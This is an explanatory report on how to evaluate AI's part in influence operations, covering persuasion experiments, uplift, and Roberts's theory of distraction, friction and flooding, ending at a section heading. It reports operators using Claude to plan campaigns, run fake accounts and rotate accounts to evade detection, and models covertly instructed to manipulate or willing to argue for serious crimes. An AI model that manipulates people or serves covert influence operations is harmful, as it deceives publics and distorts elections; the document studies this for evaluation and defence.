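# Evaluating AI influence operations by distraction and flooding, not only persuasion

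## Influence operations and the tests built to assess AI's part in them

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to shape what a public believes, discusses or can find out. Governments, political parties, state broadcasters, exile movements and marketing firms for hire all run them, and governments target their own citizens as well as foreign audiences. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions, whether or not the content is true and whoever spreads it. The deception is usually about who is speaking. For example, a ministry that posts a statement under its own name is doing public relations, but it is running an influence operation if it posts the same statement under the names of two hundred invented citizens.

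Goldstein and colleagues list two purposes of influence operations besides changing opinions: stirring people who already hold a view into action, and distracting an audience from something the operator would rather it did not notice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, uses a wider definition that covers all three purposes. It counts any effort to manipulate the "information environment" with intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people as an influence operation.

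### The stages of an operation

Investigators divide operations into stages so that they can see where to interrupt them. The survey *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) covers several such schemes, including DISARM, which grew out of two earlier frameworks in 2022. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), by Nimmo and Hutchins, two researchers at Meta, gives the most detailed account. It lists ten stages: acquiring accounts and other assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating, testing a platform's defences, evading detection, posting to no particular audience, posting to a chosen audience, breaking into other people's accounts, and surviving removal. Few operations go through all ten. Writing is not a separate stage, although it is what most people first imagine a propagandist using a language model for.

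Five broader stages are enough for thinking about AI's part in influence operations: planning, writing, running accounts, getting seen and adapting. The operations that Anthropic found and shut down on its service between December 2025 and August 2026 include examples of each.

Planning means choosing an audience, a theme and timing. Staff working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals and databases of targets. Operators whom Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that profiled Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

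Someone then has to write the content. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite a single news story with opposite political slants for different readers. Goldstein and colleagues think the quality of each message probably matters far less to an operator who only wants to distract than to one who wants to persuade.

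Anyone running fake accounts has to give each one a name, a photograph and a plausible history, and keep it behaving like a real person. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand accounts on X. Its software built up ordinary-looking activity on each account before using it, and regularly renewed the cookies and IP addresses that might have exposed it as fake.

None of this has any effect unless people see it. Nimmo and Hutchins describe a "post and pray" approach, typical of a Chinese network known as Spamouflage, whose accounts often post videos without even a hashtag to attract viewers. Other operators buy advertisements, email editors or post links in sympathetic groups. The French agency's sites drew little visible interest from real readers. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic did better with a simpler method, because he had a local FM radio station that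 aired daily broadcasts of material he prepared with Claude.

Finally, operators adapt and return after platforms delete their accounts or block their websites. When Meta blocked the web addresses of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites, the operators registered hundreds of new ones. One producer of fake Bengali news rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection by Anthropic.

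### How developers test a model

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce something harmful and generally stop once they succeed. The most expensive kind exposes human participants to the model and measures the effects on them.

Most tests of political influence are of this last kind, and most of them measure persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers generally ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them read AI-written text or talk with a model, and then ask again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant rated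 a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with a model covertly instructed to push one side, while a control group read information cards that leaned the same way. Everyone then rated the belief again and faced small decisions with real consequences, some involving money. The difference between the groups is a persuasion score, which measures the model's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

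The same experiment shows the difference between capability and propensity. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines capability as what a model can do when directed to, and propensity as what it tends to do by default. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use specific manipulative techniques under one instruction. Under the other, they gave it the covert goal without telling it to manipulate, and forbade it to deceive. They counted the manipulative techniques in the transcripts under each instruction to measure how readily the model resorted to them, separately from whether participants changed their minds. A model that manipulated more often was not consistently more successful at changing minds.

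Testers have to score capability and propensity differently. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more capability never hurts on a task, while a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. They use the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so an over-cautious system and a reckless one both choose wrongly, even if they can calculate the averages. They model a capability as a curve that only rises, and a propensity as a rising curve multiplied by a falling one, which gives a hump with a band of acceptable values in the middle. Similarly, in political writing, a model can be too willing, as when it impersonates two hundred citizens on request, or not willing enough, as when it refuses to help a press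 officer draft a statement.

A model's low propensity to help can slow an operator down without stopping him. When the Central African operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, which might have led security forces to target them, Claude refused. He switched to stories that cited anonymous sources. A model may also fail a capability test despite having the ability, so failure is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability (competence) from displaying it (performance).

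Even a capable and willing model may add nothing that an operator could not get elsewhere. The word for what it adds is uplift: how much more an operator achieves with the model than with the best alternative at the same cost. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI still have search engines and whatever other tools they would normally use. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If people could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the team treats as a warning that a new ability has appeared. They also want a condition in which the AI works alone, so that testers can tell real collaboration from a person copying out the model's answer.

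Suppose a press officer can write 40 usable posts in a day unaided and 400 with a model, a ratio of 10. If the same budget would have bought 200 posts from a copywriting firm, the fair ratio is 2. Posts per day may also be the wrong measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but only loosely connected to the ability being tested. It also documents how inconsistently organisations use the word "uplift". The think tank RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, to improvement from one model version to the next.

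The best-known uplift trials so far concern weapons. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Outside graders then scored the plans.

Developers test models before release partly because their own safety frameworks commit them to some tests, and partly because testing afterwards is often too late. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. With a hosted model, the developer can ban an account but loses sight of the material once an operator has posted it elsewhere. Governments have an interest in testing too. The UK AI Safety Institute says in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*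 that it aims to estimate the "counterfactual impact" of models on bad actors, meaning the difference a model makes to what they could have done anyway. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that testers need to work out how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, rather than worry about whether it passes a task. That route is fairly clear for a biological weapon, but an influence operation can cause harm by at least three routes.

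### Belief, attention and access

In an invented case, a tank bursts at a fertiliser plant and kills nine workers. The district government had skipped the plant's last two safety inspections, and an inspector's report on a public website documents this. The officials responsible would like everyone to forget the accident before the spring election.

They could try to change what residents believe, using accounts that pose as neighbours to argue that one of the dead men had ignored an alarm, or that an inspection would have found nothing wrong. This is persuasion, which means moving a person's belief, attitude or intended behaviour towards a chosen position. It has worked if somebody who blamed the district comes to blame the dead man instead.

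They could instead try to shift residents' attention. The same accounts would post about the new stadium, the heroism of the fire crews and a rumour about the football coach, without disputing the inspector's report. This is distraction, which draws attention from one subject to another without arguing about the first. A resident may still think the district was to blame but stop talking about it because nobody else is.

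Or the district could make the report harder to find by taking it off its website and putting a paper copy in a reading room that opens two mornings a week. This is friction, which means increasing the time, effort or money people need to reach particular information without banning it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who studies censorship in China, compares it to a tax. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives China's blocking of foreign websites as the classic case, since people can get round the block with special software but have to spend time and money to do it. She told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, in 2018 that most internet users are impatient, so making one thing slightly easier to reach and another slightly harder can have a big effect on what they read.

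Flooding means publishing so much material that it dilutes or displaces other information. The district's contractor might set up forty websites and fill them with articles about the plant's history, its job openings and its safety award, until a search for the plant's name brings up little else. Fear means deterring people from speaking or reading by threatening punishment. If the police summon a nurse who posted the names of the dead, her colleagues will probably be afraid to post anything similar. According to Roberts, the Chinese authorities reserve fear mostly for journalists, activists and others with a large following, and use friction and flooding on everybody else.

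These categories overlap, and flooding and distraction are particularly easy to confuse because flooding is often a means of distracting people. The stadium posts are both if there are thousands of them. But the district could also distract the town without flooding, through one well-timed announcement of a tax cut. And the forty websites may not distract anybody. A resident who is determined to find the report stays interested in it but has more to search through, so the flood works as friction. Roberts defines flooding as censorship through "distraction or dilution", and says that it too acts as a tax on information. She and her co-authors estimate that Chinese government workers post some 448 million comments a year under pseudonyms, mostly to cheer for the government rather than to argue with its critics.

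The methods available to an operator depend on what he controls. The district government can edit a website and send police, but a foreign agency or a marketing firm usually has neither option. In democracies, free-speech laws also restrict fear and friction, so Roberts expects relatively more flooding there.

Suppose researchers run a persuasion test in the fertiliser town. Before talking to a model, residents rate their agreement with "the district government is to blame" at 80 out of 100 on average. Afterwards they rate it at 71, while a control group that read one-sided cards drops only to 77, so the model's effect is six points. But if the officials had chosen the stadium posts or the reading room instead, residents might still answer 80 whenever anybody asked. A test of belief would then show no effect, even though residents would no longer be thinking about the accident by the election.

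If operators mostly work on attention and access, it is unclear what anyone can learn about the danger from a persuasion score. One view is that persuasion is still the right thing to measure. Another is that evaluators should measure distraction, friction and flooding directly. A third is that AI changes little in either case, because operators already have enough text but lack an audience.

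## The case for measuring persuasion

How people vote depends partly on what they believe, and governments adjust policy to what they think voters will accept. Anyone who can change beliefs cheaply and on a large scale can therefore influence who governs and how. Persuasion is also easier to measure than most kinds of political influence, because a randomised experiment can show whether a conversation changed someone's mind. The effects of AI persuasion are also large. Conversations with AI models have moved attitudes by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and even that can matter in a close race.

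AI developers also have a practical reason to start with persuasion. An operation's reach depends on its accounts, budget and platforms, which a developer can't observe before releasing a model. But the developer can test how convincing the model is by having people talk to it.

### The persuasion experiment

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers £5 to enter the centre, and researchers want to know whether a model can persuade people to support the charge. They recruit 1,000 adults through a website that pays people to take surveys. Everybody rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100, and the average is 45. A computer assigns 500 people at random to a treatment group and the other 500 to a control group. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness.

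The treatment group chats for ten minutes with a model that has instructions to argue for the charge. The control group chats with a model about gardening. Everybody then rates the charge again. The average is now 56 in the treatment group and 47 in the control group, so

effect = 56 − 47 = 9 points.

The treatment group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first question had made people think about traffic. Subtracting the control group's rise from the treatment group's removes the change that the argument didn't cause.

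Some of the nine points could still be luck. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is

25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.6,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12 points. The first rating helps to narrow this. Somebody who starts at 80 will usually finish near 80, so researchers can adjust for starting points and treat only the unpredicted part of each final answer as noise. If that part has a standard deviation of 15, the interval shrinks to about 7 to 11. Measuring a one-point effect to within half a point would still take about 7,000 people in each group, which is one reason why the studies in this field are so big.

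A nine-point effect could mean that everybody moved by nine points, or that 18% of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. The number also depends on what the control group did. The same model would score lower if the control group were given the one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues used than if it chatted about gardening.

### How far models move people

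The UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest study of this kind, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The team varied the models' size, instructions and training to learn what makes a model persuasive, as well as how persuasive it is.

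A model told to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people have worried about microtargeting since the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

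The team also tried post-training, which is further training after a model's main training. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift a listener's opinion most. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open models they tested. It also made a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, the team estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds about 1.6 points. A developer who tests only its largest model, as released, may therefore underestimate how persuasive an operator could make a smaller one.

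More persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate overall. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that an operator who combined all the best techniques would move people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at first, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive, since one model became no more convincing when the team told it to make things up. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model told to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

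Rand was also a senior author of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used real elections. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, and each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports shifts of about ten points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) among voters who opposed the model's candidate. The biggest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This may be because people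 are easier to persuade on subjects they have heard less about, and most Americans in 2024 probably already had opinions about Trump.

Vargiu and Nai note that roughly a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' study remained a month later. The models were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

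The comparison with advertising is less certain than the effects themselves. Rand's team put the shift among Trump voters at about four times the effect of ads that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots and ads within a single experiment. Some of their 5,267 participants discussed immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage with a chatbot, and others watched a campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the ads were about equally persuasive. This direct comparison deserves more weight than one across different elections and samples, although the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

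Newer models can out-persuade skilled humans, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved people by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did worse than the debaters. The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared.

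This matters for politics because a campaign with the best model could beat a rival that has better arguments. If both campaigns have the model, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying it gains influence, because the company can decide which positions the model can be used to argue for.

When the same team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Whether 1.9 points is a lot depends on how often people have such conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

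### From attitudes to actions

If the worry is about votes and policy, a change on a 0–100 scale matters mainly because people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. Participants talked with a model for about seven minutes and could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

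These large effects on people's actions strengthen the case for worrying about persuasion, but the experiments also weaken the case for measuring it with attitude scales. In the first experiment, the correlation between attitude change and signatures was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. The reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and needed prompting to sign. A developer that ranked its models by attitude change could easily misjudge which one is most dangerous for getting people to act.

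### Manipulation and willingness

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published some of their results when it released the model. On public policy, talking to the model strengthened or reversed people's beliefs more often than reading one-sided cards did, and made them more willing to sign a petition. Instructing the model to manipulate people made no significant difference to these outcomes, although it raised the share of replies with manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, from 8.8% to 30.3%. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that maligned another group were more likely to. These last two findings are only correlations, since the researchers did not assign individual techniques at random.

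The results also varied a lot by subject and country. The model was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about health. Indian participants usually responded differently from British and American ones. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model on the subjects and in the places where people will use it. Most of the political experiments so far took place in Britain and the United States, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would affect an election in Malaysia, for example.

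Researchers can't ethically run such experiments on the most harmful topics, such as persuading volunteers to join a terrorist group. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing only whether a model will try to persuade. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval counts any content that appears meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions as an attempt. The eval covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, which range from harmless opinions through controversial politics and conspiracy theories to violent crime.

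For each topic, the model under test is told to persuade a user of a particular statement. A second model plays the user, who firmly disagrees. A third model decides whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. The third model agreed with human judges 84% of the time. It was much worse at grading how hard the persuader was trying, so the test records only whether there was an attempt. Kowal and colleagues don't score whether the persuasion succeeds, because a simulated listener may not respond as a person would and an argument that fails with one listener may work on another.

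Every model tested was willing to argue for harmless statements, and most were willing to argue for controversial ones and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with serious crimes, but tried to persuade the user to commit them in 59 cases out of 100. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse requests for help with crimes, but not requests to persuade someone to commit them.

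Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated their test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, and report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious crimes. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in only about 35% of cases. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason for longer, its rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. So developers can fix the problem, but they can also undo the fix in the next release, and a cheap automated test is a good way to catch that.

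The test is less informative about ordinary politics because it counts attempts by topic and can't detect who is asking or how they will use the text. For example, a councillor and someone running fake accounts may both ask for the same argument for a congestion charge.

### What the experiments leave out

A persuasion experiment is very different from looking at a phone on the bus. Researchers pay participants for their attention, so the model doesn't have to win it. Participants hear from one speaker, and nobody interrupts to disagree. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' study even knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

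Hackenburg and colleagues describe the attention in their petition experiments as "captive" and think engagement may be hard to scale outside a paid survey. The *Science* study also questions whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a model. Its participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two and still been paid. This suggests that they found the conversation interesting once they were in it, but doesn't show that they would have started one. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's own summary of that study, says there is little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale.

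In a real campaign, opponents would also respond to any chatbot that seemed to be persuading people, for example by warning that it was politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom were warned before talking to ChatGPT that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning made the model less persuasive.

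For influence operations, the biggest gap in these experiments is mass posting on social media, which is how most such operations work. Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess models as a tool for generating content for influence campaigns. The debater study did not test mass posting either, but in it Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them, so exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for moving a large public. The closest any of these experiments came to testing a post was a 200-word message in the *Science* study, which moved readers by 6 to 7 points, but the researchers had paid those readers to look at it. A thousand posts might also change beliefs through repetition or by making a view look popular, and testing a single conversation can't measure either effect.

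Supporters of persuasion tests have a good reply, which is that a controlled measure of one mechanism is worth more than a vague measure of all of them. If somebody tried to measure "AI's effect on public opinion" as a whole, the result would mix up the model's contribution with the news, the economy and the platforms' own decisions, and there would be no control group to separate them. A persuasion experiment isolates one quantity, which other people can then combine with their own estimates:

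average shift in the public = share of people reached × average shift per person reached.

Suppose an operator gets 2% of voters into a conversation that moves each of them by 10 points. The average shift across all voters is 0.2 points, which falls to about 0.03 if only 14% of it remains after several months, as in the debater study. Another operator might reach 40% of voters with posts that move each reader by half a point, which also averages 0.2 points across all voters. Both calculations require an estimate of the shift per person, and experiments are the best way to get one.

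The artificial setting has some advantages too. If a model can't persuade people who are paid to listen, one conversation with it is unlikely to persuade people who aren't, so a low score is reassuring about persuasion in single conversations. Developers also often need to know only whether a new model is more persuasive than the last. Hackenburg and colleagues think such comparisons are likely to hold outside their sample even if the absolute numbers don't, because earlier research found that effects in paid online samples correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative ones.

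Persuasion tests are therefore a sound way to study operations that work by changing minds. But the formula gives zero for any operation that doesn't change beliefs, such as the forty websites in the fertiliser town, no matter how well the operation works.

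## The case for measuring distraction, friction and flooding

Research on censorship in China suggests that the Chinese government, one of the world's largest influence operators, often has aims other than changing minds. Its employees hardly ever argue with anyone in the posts they write under pseudonyms. If other operators work the same way, a model could be very useful to them without being at all persuasive.

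### Censorship as a tax on information

Anyone in China with a little money and patience can get round most of the censorship, so it is a poor way to keep information from everybody. In her doctoral thesis, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, Roberts (2014) argues that it works anyway, because people have far more to read than time to read it and mostly settle for whatever is easiest to get.

A summary of *Censored*, Roberts's 2018 book, explains this using the economic concept of elastic demand. Demand for a product is elastic if a small price rise makes many buyers switch to something else, which tends to happen when there are good substitutes. For a blocked article, the trouble of finding, buying and setting up software to reach it acts like a price, and the substitutes are all the other articles on the internet. Demand for most political news is therefore elastic, except in a crisis, when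 people want a particular piece of information badly enough to go to that trouble.

Roberts's main example is Google. The company found that slowing a search by 400 milliseconds reduced the number of searches by 0.44%. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and the government responded by letting through only about a quarter of requests to services such as Gmail. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. The slow connections can't explain the whole fall, since the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong site and a big Chinese network operator dropped Google search. But most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese email services, and many didn't know that the government had slowed Gmail down. Some who did know kept using it as a protest.

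This difference is central to Roberts's theory because people who notice censorship may resent it or become curious, while people who merely find a website slow usually go elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city-dwellers, only about half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, existed and could be bypassed. About 5% of everyone surveyed had ever bypassed it. Most of those who knew it could be bypassed but hadn't done so said they had no reason to, didn't know how or couldn't be bothered, and very few mentioned fear.

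The blocking doesn't have to be thorough either. In *The Locknet*, a study of how China controls its internet, Batke and Edelson (2025) report that between 3% and 25% of "sensitive" traffic gets past the network filters even when nobody is trying to evade them. They call this "good enough" censorship, because blocking the rest would take a lot of resources and achieve little.

Information can also be hard to obtain because nobody has gathered it. For example, each American police department may publish its own crime figures, but a reader who wants a national picture has to collect them from thousands of departments. Roberts therefore distinguishes how accessible information is from how far somebody has already aggregated it. A government creates friction by making information less accessible or scattering it, and it floods by neatly packaging the material it prefers and putting it where people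 can hardly avoid it.

Air pollution in Beijing shows how friction and flooding work, and how they can fail. The American embassy measured the pollution every hour and published the results on Twitter, which the government blocked. The government published its own, lower figures. Some residents told Roberts in 2010 that the worst days were "foggy", although anyone could have bought a monitor or looked out of the window. Around the start of 2012, an organisation called Green Beagle began reposting the embassy's figures on a website that people in China could open. Within a month, residents had filed more than 1,500 petitions for better data, and the city promised to publish it. Roberts concludes that friction and flooding work best on information that only the government holds, such as evidence of corruption at the top, and worst on information that a rival group has a reason to collect and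 publish.

### What each tactic costs a government

A threat only works if people know about it, so fear is the most visible of the three tactics. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts explains that when people notice censorship, they learn that there is something worth hiding and may go looking for it (the Streisand effect). Obvious censorship can also make a government look weak. A government could intimidate people one by one when only journalists and a few others could reach the public, but it can't credibly threaten everyone who has a phone. Threatening a few popular bloggers still makes sense, because if they write less, there is less for everyone else to find.

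Friction is less conspicuous, but a government has to pay for filters and moderators and make internet companies cooperate. It also hurts business. Roberts told the American commission that in one survey 71% of US companies operating in China complained of losses or difficulties from blocked websites. And friction fails when people want information enough to put up with the inconvenience. After a huge explosion in Tianjin in 2015, many more people than usual used software to get round the firewall. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) argues that the same can happen when a government suddenly blocks something people use every day.

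Flooding avoids both problems. It makes the alternatives easier to find instead of making the unwanted information harder to find, so it draws no attention to what the government wants to hide, and a government can use it in a crisis, when friction is weakest. It requires a lot of material and people to coordinate its release. Chinese training documents for propaganda officials describe how one local government did this when it wanted to build an unpopular chemical plant. It contacted as many newspapers as it could, gave them scientific studies that found little environmental risk, and hired experts to post in online forums.

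In that example, flooding is hard to separate neatly from persuasion. The officials flooded the local media with arguments, presumably hoping that residents would believe them. Flooding is a way of delivering material, which can be persuasive, distracting or neither.

Nobody knows what flooding alone costs the Chinese government. Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 85 budget documents from Chinese offices involved in internet censorship. In 2021 he estimated that such offices spend more than $6.6 billion a year, or about $7 for each of the country's 900 million internet users. The estimate leaves out the main central office, which doesn't publish its budget, and what private companies spend on censoring their own users, but it includes police technology budgets that may also pay for other things. Fedasiuk found that the offices both silence critics and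 generate "noise" to crowd out sensitive discussions, but the budgets don't show how much they spend on each.

### The leaked emails from Zhanggong

Much of this noise comes from what people in China call the 50 Cent Party, after a rumour that the government pays its members 50 Chinese cents (about 8 US cents) per post. Until 2017, journalists, activists and most scholars believed the party's job was to argue with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) admit in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that they had believed this too.

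They changed their minds because of a leak. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails to and from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. The government's commenters had emailed copies of their posts to the office to show they had done their work. The posts were scattered among screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments, so journalists had pulled out only a few examples. King and colleagues went through 2,341 emails and extracted 43,757 posts.

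More than 200 government agencies had written 99.3% of the posts. The writers worked for the propaganda office itself and for bodies such as the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. The researchers found no sign that anybody received 50 cents, or any other extra pay, and they think that posting was part of the job. They also looked for automated accounts and concluded that a person had written each post.

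To find out what the posts were for, the team sorted them into five categories:

- taunting foreign countries or supporters of Western democracy;
- arguing about a controversial subject, including attacks on critics and praise for leaders in the course of a debate;
- uncontroversial praise or suggestions, such as thanks for a housing programme;
- factual reporting, such as an announcement that a motorway would be free over a holiday;
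- cheerleading, such as "I love China" or tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

Two people who independently coded posts agreed 93% of the time. The team coded 200 randomly chosen leaked posts and found no taunts or arguments. If 5% of all the leaked posts had been taunts or arguments, the chance of drawing none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000. After a long search, the team found a few such posts. In one, the author disputed a well-known businessman's claim that a villa in New York cost less than one in Beijing, because the "villa" was a warehouse more than four hours' drive from the city.

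The team then used software to estimate each category's share of the whole collection. The software estimates the shares directly instead of labelling every post, because a method that labels most posts correctly can still get the totals badly wrong. For example, someone who predicts peace between every pair of countries every year will be right about 99.9% of the time, but will put the number of wars at zero.

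About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading. The researchers compared them with 128 posts by people whom other users had publicly accused of belonging to the 50 Cent Party. Of those 128 posts, 65% were taunts or arguments and only 5% were cheerleading. The accusers seem to have picked the wrong people. The few accused people the team could identify included a comedian, a marketing executive and a former chief economist of the World Bank. Anyone who studies influence operations by collecting suspicious-looking posts could make the same mistake, because angry nationalist posts attract more suspicion than tributes to martyrs.

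The commenters may have reported only their cheerful posts to the office. To check, the team downloaded everything they could find from 498 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, that were named in the emails. They then looked for commenters the emails didn't mention by searching for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded the district government's posts. They did this first in Zhanggong and then in 100 other counties, chosen at random from 1,338 that had a similar set-up. The table gives King and colleagues' estimates for each group as percentages, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

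| Posts | Taunting or arguing | Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | Factual reporting | Cheerleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused of being commenters | 65 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| In the leaked emails | Near 0 | 14 | Small | 80 |
| From Weibo accounts named in the emails | 6 | 23 | 20 | 51 |
| From other suspected accounts in Zhanggong | 4 | 22 | 16 | 57 |
| From suspected accounts in 100 other counties | 8 | 9 | 18 | 64 |

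The commenters seem to have reported their most cheerful posts, since cheerleading falls from 80% to 51% when all posts from the named accounts are included. But taunts and arguments remain rare in every group except the accused. The figures for other counties are the least certain, because the search rule might also pick up ordinary people who like their local government and have few followers.

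The team tested the rule with a survey. Posing as ordinary citizens, they sent private messages to suspected commenters, complimented them on a post and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. They put the same question to known commenters from the leaked emails and to a random sample of users who didn't fit the rule. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, compared with 57% of the known commenters and 19% of the ordinary users. The closeness of the first two figures is good evidence that most of the suspected commenters were real ones. It can't show that all of them were, especially since only 6.5% of people replied and the team kept the sample sizes secret to protect those involved.

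### How many posts there are

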